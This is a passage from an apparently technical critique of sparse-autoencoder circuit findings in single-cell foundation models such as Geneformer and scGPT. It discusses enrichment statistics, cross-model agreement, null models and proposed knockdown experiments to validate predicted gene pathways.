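The p-value rises more than twentyfold, although the feature and its genes are the same. With 1,000 terms, the first result passes the Benjamini–Hochberg correction on its own, but the second passes only if roughly 20 or more of the terms have p-values about that small. Timmons and colleagues advise against relying on marginal enrichments, such as those with p-values of 0.001 or 0.0001. In their own work, correcting the background tended to weaken or remove the significance of terms.

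The wrong background could also inflate the shared-term fraction. The top genes of every feature in the K562 dictionary are genes that K562 cells express, and a growing leukaemia line expresses many genes for cell division and protein production. Terms for those processes would appear more enriched in every feature's test, so unrelated features would share them more often.

The boost can't be overwhelming, because nearly half of Geneformer's features match no term. But Kendiukhov doesn't specify the background gene set, so we can't tell how many of the other labels depend on it. The obvious choice is the set of genes detected in the cells used to train each dictionary, with a separate set for the mixed dictionary. Even this would be imperfect, since a gene detected in three cells is much less likely to reach a top-20 list than one detected in every cell.

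### Labels that rest on expression data

Some annotations are based on gene-expression data, the same kind of data that Geneformer learned from. For example, a curator may assign a gene to cell division because it becomes active whenever cells divide. Geneformer could learn the same pattern from its training cells, and a match between one of its features and the cell-division annotation would then show only that two sets of expression data agree.

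We can use GO's evidence codes to identify these cases. Each annotation has a code for the type of evidence behind it, and IEP stands for "inferred from expression pattern". Removing annotations coded as IEP or HEP, its counterpart for large-scale experiments, would remove the most direct circularity. Keeping only experimental annotations is not enough, because IEP is one of the six codes that Schnoes and colleagues used to define them.

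Kendiukhov mentions no filter by evidence code. The direct effect may be small, since expression patterns are only one of many sources of evidence. In January 2015, 57% of human GO annotations came from automated methods, which mostly transfer terms based on sequence or existing database entries. STRING also uses co-expression to score links between proteins, but it supplies only about 1% of the feature matches. GO supplies 43%, and its evidence codes can't be used to filter the matches to KEGG and Reactome pathways.

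There is also an indirect circularity that no filter can remove. Researchers often choose genes to study because their expression changes together with that of known genes. The resulting experiment may be sound and have nothing to do with expression, but the gene was still chosen for its co-expression. Genes that share a function without being co-expressed are less likely to be tested, so the databases probably make co-expression look like a better guide to function than it is.

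### The unlabelled hubs in layer 5

To avoid selecting features by their labels, Kendiukhov mapped every layer 5 feature that was active on at least 0.1% of gene positions. In the resulting map, 72 features have more than 1,000 edges each. The two largest hubs are labelled "Negative Regulation of Gene Expression" and "G2/M Transition", but 8 of the top 20 have no label. Kendiukhov takes this as proof of systematic annotation bias in the earlier, selective circuits.

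These numbers aren't evidence that important features are especially likely to lack labels. Kendiukhov contrasts the 40% of top hubs that are unlabelled with the 53.8% of all features that are labelled, but the relevant comparison is with the 46.2% of all features that are unlabelled. At that rate, 20 features picked at random would include about nine without a label, slightly more than the eight among the top 20 hubs. At least 14 of the 20 hubs would have to be unlabelled for the excess to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Kendiukhov also reports that labels are no more common among the top 20 or top 100 hubs than elsewhere, and reasonably concludes that a label doesn't predict how connected a feature is, which contradicts the idea that hubs disproportionately lack labels.

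The other headline figure is a "27-fold expansion" over selective tracing. It compares the first and last columns of this table:

| | Selective, all source layers | Selective, layer 5 only | Exhaustive, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source features | 120 | 30 | 4,065 |
| Source layers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Later layers measured | 2 to 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Edges | 52,116 | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
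| Edges per source feature and later layer | 47 | 116 | 114 |

The 47 in the first column probably reflects a cap of 50 edges per later layer, so the comparison also compares a capped total with an uncapped one. The middle column is a better match. The 30 well-labelled features have almost exactly as many edges per feature and later layer as the average feature in the exhaustive map. This suggests that selecting features by label did not distort circuit density, though noise from using only 20 cells may have raised the exhaustive map's figure somewhat.

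Even so, a method that traces only labelled features can never find an unlabelled hub, however many features it covers. The selective run may have missed the labelled hubs as well. Its most connected layer 5 feature averaged 392 edges per later layer, while the twentieth-ranked hub in the exhaustive map averaged 442. This is partly because the samples were small, as 30 features drawn at random from 4,065 would usually include none of the top 20.

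A hub's label can also be misleading. The fifth-largest hub is called "Herpes simplex infection", although the input was uninfected leukaemia cells. KEGG's gene list for that infection includes hundreds of zinc-finger genes, many of which encode proteins that switch other genes off. The hub probably responds to these genes rather than to viral infection.

### What an unlabelled feature might be

An unlabelled hub might represent a process that biologists have not yet described. Its top genes could include some of the 611 with no GO terms, or genes with known functions that nobody has connected before. Kendiukhov calls these hubs "biologically uncharacterized", but the lack of a label also has several mundane explanations.

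Some unlabelled features represent familiar biology that the test missed. Kendiukhov grouped the unlabelled features in four layers by their top genes, and only 2% to 3% formed clusters. Those clusters included ribosomal proteins and the assembly of mitochondrial complexes. Whether a feature gets a label also depends on the procedure. The feature catalogue uses the 20 genes on which a feature is most active, whereas the exhaustive study uses the 50 genes whose vectors are closest to the feature's direction. Some of the eight hubs may therefore have labels in the catalogue.

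Other features may track something general about a cell or its measurement. A feature for sequencing depth could be active on many unrelated genes, and one for a gene's position in Geneformer's ranked list would be active on whichever gene is there, so neither would have a coherent list of top genes. Two results in the catalogue fit this explanation. Only 14.3% of the features that align with the main directions of variation have a label, compared with 52.5% of the rest. Of the few layer 0 features that persist through four or more layers, 3.7% have a label. Depth and list position would both vary a lot and remain useful throughout the network, although Kendiukhov did not test whether these features track either.

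An unlabelled feature may also be noise, an accident of training that would disappear if someone retrained the SAE. Kendiukhov argues that most are not noise, because they belong to co-activation modules that also contain labelled features. But nearly every feature belongs to a module. In layer 5, 97.7% of all features do, compared with 95.3% of unlabelled features. Of the 104 layer 5 features outside every module, 103 have no label. If module membership is evidence against noise, this suggests that those 103 features could well be noise.

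The eight hubs are few enough to examine one by one. Discarding half of the counts in the same cells would show which hubs respond to sequencing depth, and shuffling the order of the genes in Geneformer's input would show which respond to position. Retraining the layer 5 SAE would show which reappear. A hub that passed all three checks and had a consistent set of little-studied top genes would be a good candidate for a laboratory experiment.

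## Does agreement between two models count as independent evidence?

A circuit found in one model could be a quirk of that model's design or training. Kendiukhov replies that a second model contains many of the same links. Geneformer and scGPT differ in input format, size and training data, so if both connect the same two processes, the connection is unlikely to be a quirk of either model.

To measure the agreement, Kendiukhov gave features GO process labels and listed every ordered pair of processes joined by at least one edge. The three Geneformer runs together produced 13,698 pairs and the scGPT run produced 3,511. The two lists share 1,142 pairs, 10.6 times the average of 107.3 in 1,000 random permutations. For 303 of the shared pairs, the average size of $d$ is above 1 in both models. Kendiukhov concludes that the shared structure reflects "genuine functional relationships rather than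 model-specific artifacts".

The value of a second model depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one candidate link in ten is real, and each model shows 60% of the real links and 5% of the others. A link found in one model then has a 57% chance of being real. If the models err independently, a link found in both has a 94% chance. But if half of the first model's false links also appear in the second, finding a link in both raises the chance only from 57% to 62%.

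### What the two models have in common

Both models learned from large public collections of human cells (about 33 million cells for scGPT). In almost any such collection, the expression of cell-division genes rises and falls together, so both models would learn that pattern whether or not they learned which genes control which.

Different models can also learn the same technical patterns. Zhang and colleagues discarded some of each cell's counts and measured how the predictions for each gene shifted. The shifts in one small network had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the pretrained scGPT, even though scGPT has twice as many layers and trained on far more cells. A formula with no gene-to-gene terms matched nearly everything their small networks had in common, so networks can evidently agree closely without sharing any pathway circuits.

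The analyses of the two models also share later steps. Kendiukhov named features from the same databases in both models and traced circuits in the same way, starting from the best-annotated features. The training data for dictionaries in both models also included Tabula Sapiens cells.

Agreement between the two models could still answer the objection that circuits are accidents of one SAE training run. If the overlap is well above a fair baseline, some pattern in the links between processes persists even when the individual features don't.

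### Does the permutation allow for common labels?

Some process labels occur on far more edges than others. If "Golgi organisation" is common in both models, pairs that include it will often match by chance. A fair permutation must therefore preserve how often each label appears as a source and as a target in each model. Kendiukhov describes the procedure only as a "random label permutation", which could mean this or a less strict permutation.

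The size of the baseline doesn't settle the matter. With 1,126 processes there are about 1.27 million ordered pairs, and if all were equally likely, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{13{,}698\times 3{,}511}{1{,}126^2}\approx 38$$

The reported 107.3 is nearly three times as high, so the permutation probably preserved some of the structure or drew on fewer labels. To see how much frequencies matter, suppose that the same tenth of the labels is the most common in both models and supplies a share $s$ of the labels at each end of the pairs. The expected overlap becomes

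$$38\times\left(\frac{s^2}{0.1}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{0.9}\right)^2$$

| Share of pair ends supplied by the commonest tenth of labels | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| 10% (all labels equally common) | 38 |
| 30% | 79 |
| 50% | 293 |
| 70% | 948 |

Chance alone would produce the observed 1,142 at about 74%. The real labels are certainly uneven. Kendiukhov's network of processes has 16,002 links, an average of about 28 per process, but the median is 14 even among the better-connected processes that count as disease-related. The choice of sources concentrates the labels further, since all 3,511 scGPT pairs start from the labels of 90 features. The table still overstates the problem to the extent that the labels common in one model differ from those common in the other.

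Golgi organisation is a possible example. It is the largest Geneformer hub in the K562 run, with 8,028 targets, and is also a hub in scGPT, with 3,133. It appears in five of the top 20 shared pairs, including the first, from Golgi organisation to the insertion of proteins into membranes. With that many targets in each model, it would almost certainly have some in common even if the targets were assigned at random.

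Keeping the frequencies wouldn't be enough, because some processes have genes in common. Another of the top shared pairs runs from cholesterol biosynthesis to sterol biosynthesis. Cholesterol is a sterol, so GO places the first process inside the second, and an edge between them may reflect only the genes they have in common. A stricter baseline would compare each shared pair with other pairs of processes that have the same degree of gene overlap.

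Most of the other main hubs differ. Geneformer's include RNA methylation, the response to growth factors and cholesterol biosynthesis, whereas scGPT's are mostly for ribosomal RNA processing and mitochondrial energy production. Kendiukhov treats the models' similarities as universal properties and attributes their differences to architecture, so no disagreement between the models could count against the claim that the circuits reflect biology. The difference in hubs may also be weak evidence about architecture, because Geneformer's own hubs changed when Kendiukhov switched dictionaries. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports, from another group's SAEs, that scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer encode information differently.

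Kendiukhov could use the existing runs to count the process pairs that Geneformer's two dictionaries share on the same K562 cells, adjusting for the number of pairs in each list. If the two dictionaries agree no better than Geneformer and scGPT do, the labels and the method probably account for much of the agreement between the models.

### Do shared links predict knockdowns better?

If agreement between models picks out real links, predictions from the shared pairs should match the CRISPRi screen more often. Kendiukhov found that gene-level predictions from shared process pairs had the correct sign 57.3% of the time, compared with 56.4% for all predictions.

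The overall figure includes the shared predictions, which make up 32.8% of the full set. If their share is the same among the predictions that Kendiukhov could test, the remaining ones were right about 56.0% of the time, so agreement added 1.3 percentage points. Two independent sources that are each right 56.4% of the time would do much better when they agree:

$$\frac{0.564^2}{0.564^2+0.436^2}\approx 0.63$$

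The comparison is loose, because Kendiukhov matched processes, not the signs of individual gene predictions, and doesn't report scGPT's accuracy separately. If the 56.4% contains no real signal, agreement between the models couldn't improve it. Either way, a link's presence in both models is almost no evidence that it will predict a knockdown's effect.

### The claim about disease

Kendiukhov also reports that disease-related process pairs are 3.59 times as likely as others to appear in both models, and suggests that the models encode the biology of disease most robustly. But this claim relies on the same broad categories as the claim about central positions. Under these categories, 1,073 of the 1,126 processes are disease-related, and "transcription regulation" alone covers 739. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the categories are too broad for this coverage to be meaningful, but considers the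 3.59 figure more informative.

The number of edges could explain why the models agree more on disease-related processes. The median disease-related process has nearly five times as many edges as the median of the other processes. Processes with more edges form more pairs, so more of their pairs will match between models by chance. A fair test would compare disease-related processes with others that have the same number of edges in each model.

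The individual categories don't fit the claim well either. Oncogenic signalling has the lowest proportion of edges that belong to shared pairs, at 24%, and metabolism has the highest, at 42%. Cancer alters metabolism, but metabolic genes are also active in most healthy cells, where both models have many chances to learn which of them are active together.

### 141 hypotheses about gene geometry

Kendiukhov (2026) develops the case for cross-model testing further in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, a February study that does not use SAEs. In it, an AI system proposed, coded and tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds. Most were about scGPT's gene vectors, averaged over Tabula Sapiens cells. For example, the system tested whether the genes form loops or clusters, and whether regulators lie near their targets. The study used immune cells and two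 sets of lung cells.

It mainly shows how much the choice of null model matters. The AUROC changes in the table measure how much better a method separates regulatory gene pairs from other pairs than a simpler geometric measure does.

| Finding | With a weaker control | With a stricter control |
|---|---|---|
| Genes form loops | Significant in at least 11 of 12 layers in each dataset | Significant in 0 of 24 tests after rewiring that kept each gene's number of neighbours |
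| Random-walk distance identifies regulatory pairs better than straight-line distance | AUROC up 0.017, significant in all three datasets | Up 0.008 with co-expression matched, no longer significant in two datasets |
| "Bridge curvature" identifies regulatory pairs | AUROC up 0.079, positive in all 24 tests | No combination of dataset and gene split passed |
| Gene clusters match known activation and repression | AUROC up 0.078 | Up 0.094, positive in all 22 tests |

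The last finding is the strongest in the study, but only some of its information comes from the model, because it combines scGPT's geometry with TRRUST's records of which factors activate or repress which genes. About 40 of the 141 hypotheses had results in the predicted direction. About 27 passed their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test, which compares a result with the toughest of all the null models.

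The results also varied by tissue. In the final strict audit, the signal exceeded the threshold by 0.012 in immune cells but fell short by 0.008 in one lung dataset and by 0.023 in the other. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells have unusually distinct regulatory programmes, or that the databases describe them better. If the second explanation is right, whether a finding passes the audit depends partly on how much biologists already know about the tissue.

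For the cross-model tests, Kendiukhov took about 320 genes per dataset and aligned their scGPT and Geneformer vectors with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate most strongly. The average correlation was 0.80, and a gene's nearest neighbour in the other model was the same gene 72% of the time. But none of 19 other methods reliably matched genes between the models, and their average success rate was below 1%. This is probably because canonical correlation analysis is fitted to known matches, while most of the other methods have to find matches without them. Kendiukhov concludes that the models share an overall arrangement of genes but not each gene's coordinates.

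This broad agreement appeared in all three datasets. When Kendiukhov compared regulatory motifs (small patterns of regulation) instead, the two models' motifs overlapped significantly only in immune cells. Circuits are also specific patterns, so the models may agree on them less consistently too.

Kendiukhov calls consistency across models "the strongest test of biological reality" and recommends it as a standard step. The study compares the agreement to independently drawn maps of a city that place the landmarks in the same positions. But the agreement may not be independent evidence, because both models received cells from the same tissue datasets, and co-expression in those cells could produce a similar arrangement. The study's control for co-expression halved the advantage of random-walk distance, but Kendiukhov doesn't report applying it to the agreement between models.

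### Comparisons that would be more independent

Researchers could build a plain correlation network by fitting a linear model that predicts each gene from the others in the same cells. They would put its gene vectors through the same SAE, enrichment tests and ablations, then compare its process pairs with Geneformer's. If a correlation network with 3,511 pairs also shares about 1,100 of them with Geneformer, co-expression is enough to explain Geneformer's agreement with scGPT.

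Simple methods may perform about as well as foundation models. Zhang and colleagues built gene vectors just by counting which genes appear in the same cells. When used to identify gene pairs that share a GO process, these vectors had an AUROC of 0.602, compared with 0.595 for scGPT's gene vectors. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) also compares simple pipelines with large models on identical data splits.

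Two models could train on cells from different people, preferably from different laboratories and sequencing platforms. Agreement between them would then be harder to attribute to particular datasets. Public collections often include the same cells under different names, so the training data must be checked for overlap. *Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics* (2026) removed datasets that matched its benchmark's sources. To check for duplicates, it then compared 86,843 of the removed cells with every remaining cell, using fingerprints based on which genes were detected and their counts. But even datasets with no donors in common would share ordinary human co-expression.

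A link that appears in models of both human and mouse cells has probably persisted through tens of millions of years of evolution, which suggests that it matters to the cell. But evolution also preserves co-expression, so a shared link wouldn't show that one process influences the other. Curators also often copy GO terms between related genes, so the human and mouse labels wouldn't be independent.

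*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues) trains a single set of sparse features across the layers of two vision models, so that their circuits can be compared directly. A version for Geneformer and scGPT could run the same cells through both models and look for shared circuits before anyone labels the features. The comparison would no longer depend on the databases, but the two models would still share training data.

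Researchers could train small versions of both models on data in which each gene's counts are shuffled across cells, then trace their circuits in the usual way. Shuffling preserves how often each gene appears but destroys its co-expression with other genes, so any agreement between the models would have to come from gene frequencies, the databases or the method. A second shuffle could also preserve the number of genes detected in each cell, which would show how much sequencing depth adds to the agreement. If the models trained on shuffled data still shared ten times as many process pairs as the permutations predict, the original ratio of 10.6 would not be evidence of biology.

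## What outside evidence would confirm a discovered pathway

Better null models can show that a circuit reflects more than the procedure behind it, but only measurements on cells can show that cells contain the pathway. These measurements should have played no part in training the model, training its SAEs or naming its features. They vary widely in how much they can establish:

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What a positive result would establish | What it would leave open |
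|---|---|---|
| Annotations that curators add after the features have their names | The circuit grouped genes correctly before the databases did | Whether either process affects the other |
| Binding between two proteins, or between a transcription factor and DNA | The two are in physical contact | Whether the contact changes anything |
| Knockdowns in the same type of cell | Turning down one gene changes another | How many steps lie between them |
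| Repeated measurements after a knockdown | Which genes respond first | Whether the early responders cause the later changes |
| Combined knockdown and rescue, planned in advance | The first gene acts through the second | Whether the same is true in other cells |

### Later annotations and binding data

For the circuit study, Kendiukhov named features using GO's January 2024 release, KEGG release 109, Reactome version 87, STRING version 12.0 and TRRUST version 2. Curators regularly update the larger databases, so checking the circuits against later releases would be an easy test. The 87 pairs of processes that Kendiukhov counts as novel and that appear in all four runs would be a good place to start. If the circuits grouped genes correctly, curators should since have assigned more genes to both processes in these pairs than in comparable pairs.

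The comparison pairs should involve genes with similar numbers of annotations, because well-studied genes gain new annotations fastest. The new annotations should also come from evidence other than expression patterns. Even a clear success would confirm only that the two processes share genes.

Binding data are physical evidence that doesn't depend on what curators think a gene does. Laboratories can map where a transcription factor binds to DNA and find which proteins bind to each other. But transcription factors bind at many sites where they have no detectable effect on nearby genes, so binding data are most useful alongside a knockdown. If reducing a factor lowers a gene's RNA and the factor also binds next to that gene, it is more likely to act on the gene directly than through a long chain of intermediate steps.

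### Knockdowns in matching cells, followed over time

The existing K562 screen gave little support to the gene-level predictions, but it could not test every circuit fairly. Kendiukhov found 201 immune-related process pairs in the runs with the mixed dictionary or Tabula Sapiens cells, and 89% of them were absent from the K562 circuits. One pair runs from the response to cytokines, the signalling proteins of the immune system, to the point at which a cell commits to copying its DNA. This fits the fact that cytokines make some immune cells multiply. K562 is a leukaemia line that lacks normal immune signalling, so a CRISPRi screen in human T cells would be a better test of this link.

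T cells would also be closer to Geneformer's training data, since Chen and colleagues excluded lines like K562. A failure in K562 could therefore mean either that Geneformer learned nothing about regulation or that it learned about regulation in healthier cells.

Timing helps to separate direct from indirect effects. Suppose gene A raises gene B, gene B raises gene C, and all three RNAs have the same average lifetime. If production of A's RNA suddenly drops, the three genes approach their new levels at different speeds:

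| Time since the drop, in RNA lifetimes | A: share of final change | B: share of final change | C: share of final change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row corresponds to a screen that measures cells only after several days. By then all three genes have changed, so the result looks the same as if A controlled B and C separately. Earlier samples would show B changing before C.

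The order in which genes change isn't conclusive, because a direct target with long-lived RNA can change more slowly than an indirect target with short-lived RNA. CRISPRi also makes the timing less precise, since it stops new RNA but leaves the existing protein in place. A more precise method is to tag the protein so that a drug makes the cell destroy it, often within an hour or two.

### The edge from DNA repair to the kinetochore

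Kendiukhov interprets the edge from feature 3717 to the kinetochore feature as the safeguard that stops damaged cells from dividing. As a prediction about genes, however, the edge means only that turning down the genes behind feature 3717 should lower the RNA levels of kinetochore genes.

A cell that loses a repair gene accumulates damage, which should make the checkpoint more active, whereas the circuit edge predicts less kinetochore RNA. Both could happen in the same cell, because checkpoint proteins can become active while the genes for building kinetochores are expressed less.

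The edge also doesn't identify which genes are involved. Ablation changes the vectors of many genes at once, so the edge would look the same whether one or all of the 100 gene pairs that Kendiukhov derives from it were correct.

Before running laboratory experiments, researchers could narrow this gap computationally by deleting one gene at a time from each cell's ranked list, running Geneformer and recording whether the kinetochore feature's activation falls. If deleting a gene doesn't change the activation, the model predicts no effect of that gene for a laboratory to test.

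Two of feature 3717's top genes, CDK1 and CDC20, would be bad choices of genes to test because cells need both to divide. Without them, cells stall in G2 (the phase between copying DNA and dividing) or during division, when kinetochore RNA is plentiful, so the average could rise for reasons unrelated to repair. It would be better to search the feature's full list for genes with experimental evidence of a role in repair and no known role in division. If the list has none, the "DNA Repair" label is wrong and there is no repair claim to test.

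Suppose the repair gene RAD51 is on the list. For the other end of the edge, NDC80, NUF2, SPC24 and SPC25 are natural choices if the kinetochore feature is active on them, because they encode the four parts of a single kinetochore complex.

The prediction about cells might be that, in K562 cells, lowering RAD51 RNA by at least 70% lowers the combined RNA of the four kinetochore genes by at least 20%, compared with control cells in the same phase of the cell cycle. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the researchers should fix them before they see any results.

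Cells that lose RAD51 tend to accumulate in G2, when kinetochore genes are most active. Average kinetochore RNA could then rise even if every G2 cell makes less of it. Researchers should therefore compare cells in the same phase. They can identify the phase by staining DNA, because a G2 cell has twice as much as a cell that hasn't begun copying its DNA. Inferring the phase from RNA would be circular, since the usual methods rely on genes much like the ones under test. To test the safeguard as well, researchers would need to measure the share of cells that enter division, along with proteins such as the modified forms that appear when a cell detects broken DNA.

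**The controls.** Each one excludes a different explanation:

- Two or more guide RNAs for RAD51, and others that target no gene, show whether CRISPRi itself causes the change.
- An extra copy of RAD51 that the guides cannot silence should prevent the change. If it doesn't, the guides are probably affecting some other gene.
- Turning down genes that slow growth about as much as RAD51 does, but have no role in repair, shows whether any sick cell makes less kinetochore RNA.
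- Other genes that are active in G2, with similar expression levels, show whether the effect is specific to the kinetochore.

The prediction is wrong if RAD51 falls as planned and the 95% confidence interval for the change in kinetochore RNA excludes a drop of 20% or more. The claim of a specific link is also wrong if the growth controls cause the same drop, or if all G2 genes fall together.

K562 cells lack working p53, a protein that normally helps to halt damaged cells and turn down their division genes, so the experiment would be worth repeating in RPE1 cells, which have working p53. A positive result in RPE1 alone would support the biology but would not confirm the circuit edge, which came from K562.

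One success would also be little evidence for the other edges. A laboratory could test 20 edges alongside 20 decoys. Each decoy would keep an edge's source gene but replace its target with an equally variable gene from a feature that did not respond to the ablation. If the predicted effect appeared for 10 edges and 2 decoys, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

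### Does one gene act through another?

Kendiukhov proposes a chain from repair to the kinetochore through a "DNA Damage Response" feature, so testing it in cells requires a gene to represent the middle step. FOXM1 would be a good candidate if it is among that feature's genes. It encodes a transcription factor that switches on many genes for G2 and cell division, and damage signals can inhibit it.

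Suppose that removing RAD51 lowers kinetochore RNA from 100 to 70, and removing FOXM1 lowers it to 50. Neither result shows whether RAD51 acts through FOXM1, but combining the interventions can:

| Intervention | Kinetochore RNA if RAD51 acts only through FOXM1 | Kinetochore RNA if the two act separately |
|---|---|---|
| Remove RAD51 | 70 | 70 |
| Remove FOXM1 | 50 | 50 |
| Remove both | 50 | 20 |
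| Remove RAD51, hold FOXM1 at its normal activity | 100 | 70 |

If RAD51 acts only through FOXM1, removing RAD51 makes no further difference once FOXM1 is gone. In the rescue, shown in the last row, keeping FOXM1 normal blocks the only route in the first case and has no effect in the second. Results that fall between the two columns would suggest that RAD51 acts partly through FOXM1.

The double knockdown is harder to interpret when CRISPRi leaves some FOXM1 behind. Suppose 40% of FOXM1 activity remains after either knockdown alone, and 16% after both. If the other 50 units of kinetochore RNA don't depend on FOXM1, each single knockdown gives 70 units and the double gives 58. The second knockdown lowers the RNA further even though RAD51 acts only through FOXM1. If the two knockdowns acted independently, the double would give 40 units if their effects add or 49 if they multiply, and ordinary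 measurement error could easily hide the difference between 49 and 58.

Rescue avoids that problem, but too much FOXM1 could raise kinetochore gene expression in any cell, whether or not RAD51 normally affects those genes through FOXM1. The researchers should add the same amount of FOXM1 to cells with normal RAD51 and check that kinetochore RNA stays near 100. If damage signals disable the FOXM1 protein without changing its RNA, an extra copy of the gene may not restore its activity. The rescue would then need a version of FOXM1 that those signals can't disable.

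Planning the test in advance matters because someone who can pick the genes, phase, time point and scale after seeing the data will usually find a combination that fits the circuit.

### A simulated network where the links are known

In real cells, a prediction can fail because the reference is incomplete. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* by simulating cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network they specified themselves. Each gene has ten regulators, picked at random from the other 127, and each link has a random sign and strength. A second version of the network, with half the links rewired, represents a different cell type.

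Expression in the simulation follows

$$d\mathbf{x}=(R\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\gamma})\,dt+\sigma\,d\mathbf{w}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of the 128 genes, $R$ holds the regulatory links, $\mathbf{b}$ is a baseline, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is the perturbation and the last term is random noise. The direct effect of a perturbation is $R\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, and its effect once the cell has settled is $-R^{-1}\boldsymbol{\gamma}$. For example, suppose that B changes by 0.8 for each unit of A, and C by 0.5 for each unit of B. Lowering A by one unit directly affects only B, but B eventually falls by 0.8 and C by 0.4.

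Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained a new copy of scGPT on 8 million unperturbed cells. They then attached STATE, a network that predicts how cells respond to perturbations, and trained the two together on another 5 million unperturbed cells and about a million perturbed ones. The combined model distinguished perturbations well. Its prediction was closer to the correct average profile than to another perturbation's 96% of the time. But its error across all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from always predicting the average response.

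They used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which inputs the model relied on. It starts from one predicted value and works backwards through the network, dividing the value among the inputs at each layer. They calculated one relevance score for the input that identifies the perturbed gene and another for that gene's expression in an unperturbed cell. They also masked the gene and recorded how the predictions changed.

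| Source of the score | Finds direct links? | Finds their signs? | Matches settled effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured response of the simulated cells | Best | Best | Best |
| Relevance of the perturbation input | About as well as the model's predicted response | About as well as the model's predicted response | Slightly better than the predicted response |
| Relevance of the gene's expression | Modestly, but above the null (p = 0.001) | No | No |
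| Masking the gene | Weakly, close to the null | Little | Little |

The null in the table comes from rewiring the true network 999 times while keeping each gene's number of regulators and targets. For the relevance of a gene's expression, none of the rewired networks matched as well as the true one, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 rewirings. This is good evidence that the model had picked up some real links, but it doesn't measure how many.

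The last two rows are the most relevant to feature circuits, because they concern how the model uses one gene's expression to predict another's. Even though the network was fully known and the model was trained on perturbations, the scores gave some information about which links exist but almost none about whether those links raise or lower their targets. The comparison with Geneformer is loose, because a random network has no pathways or cell cycle. Ablating a feature also affects many genes at once, so features might capture group effects that an analysis of single genes would miss.

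### What happens when most links are unknown

Laboratories never have the full network, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test with much less information. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that changed most in the training data and revealed only which of them the perturbed gene regulates directly. They scored each ranking by the share of these direct targets in its top 20.

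Every method easily beat two simple controls, one with randomly chosen targets and one with shuffled perturbations, but none did significantly better on the true network than on rewired networks that kept each gene's number of links.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a method puts five of the six most-changed genes in its top 20, regardless of which are direct targets. On average, it will find 83% of the direct targets. It would find only 16% (20 out of 127) of randomly chosen target genes, so it looks excellent. But if the network is rewired so that different genes among the six are the direct targets, the method still finds 83% of them. It identifies genes that respond to the perturbation but doesn't distinguish the ones that the perturbed gene controls directly.

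Random targets test whether a method favours responsive genes, and shuffled perturbations test whether its ranking is specific to the perturbed gene. Only rewired networks test whether the method distinguishes direct links from other responses. Kendiukhov's circuits need this rewired-network control before a match with a knockdown screen can count as evidence of a regulatory link.

Relevance scores were more useful for diagnosing the model. Predictions were better when more of the relevance went to the perturbation input (rank correlation 0.90, or 0.67 after adjusting for properties of the predicted response). The scores also improved with training. After five passes through the data, the relevance of the perturbation input already beat untrained models, while the predicted response did not.

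The study also applied the method to pretrained Cell2Sentence and scGPT models that identify blood and brain cells. High relevance identified known marker genes much better than high expression did. Markers shared by two similar types of T cell had almost no relevance alone and were informative only in combination with the cell's other genes. These results are evidence that the models use sensible genes, but the check is not fully independent because the researchers chose the markers partly by their expression in the same cells.

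### Predictions that laboratories have confirmed

Some predictions from single-cell models have passed laboratory tests. The earliest came from the original Geneformer. Gladstone Institutes' *Artificial Intelligence System Predicts Consequences of Gene Modifications* describes how Christina Theodoris and colleagues used the model to predict which genes' loss would harm heart muscle cells. One was TEAD4, which nobody had linked to heart disease. Heart muscle cells beat less strongly when the researchers removed it. The researchers also used the model to find genes whose removal would make diseased cells resemble healthy ones. Removing either of two predicted genes restored the diseased cells' ability to beat.

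In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Theodoris explains that the model's role in the first discovery was to simulate perturbations, without any extra training. The experiments therefore confirmed a gene ranking. Changing the genes changed the cells, which is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that Geneformer represents the pathway from TEAD4 to a weaker heartbeat. The result would be more informative if we knew how many highly ranked genes the researchers tested and how often lower-ranked genes would have had the same effect.

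Another success confirmed a model's output. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a virtual screen of more than 4,000 drugs with C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter version of Cell2Sentence. The aim was to find a drug that would help the immune system recognise tumours, but only where a little interferon, an immune signalling protein, was already present. The model picked silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2.

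Tests in human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data, matched the prediction. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, the process by which cells display protein fragments to the immune system. A low dose of interferon had a modest effect, and the two together increased it by about 50%. The accompanying paper, *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, also presents these results as confirmation of the hypothesis.

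Testing the two treatments separately and together shows that the drug's effect depends on interferon, but it doesn't show how. When Google announced the result, teams at Yale were still working out the mechanism, and no feature circuit had predicted one. Between 10% and 30% of the model's drug hits were already known from earlier research, which is encouraging, but the announcement gives no laboratory hit rate for the new ones.

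The case closest to interpretability is SIGnature, a tool that uses attributions from foundation models to score how important each gene is in a cell. Gold, Reyes and colleagues published it in *Scoring gene importance by interpreting single-cell foundation models* (*Nature Biotechnology*, May 2026). They searched 400 studies for MS1, a set of genes that certain white blood cells activate in severe COVID-19 and sepsis. The search linked MS1 to Kawasaki disease, an inflammatory illness that mainly affects young children. In later laboratory experiments, serum from Kawasaki patients induced the MS1 state in cells.

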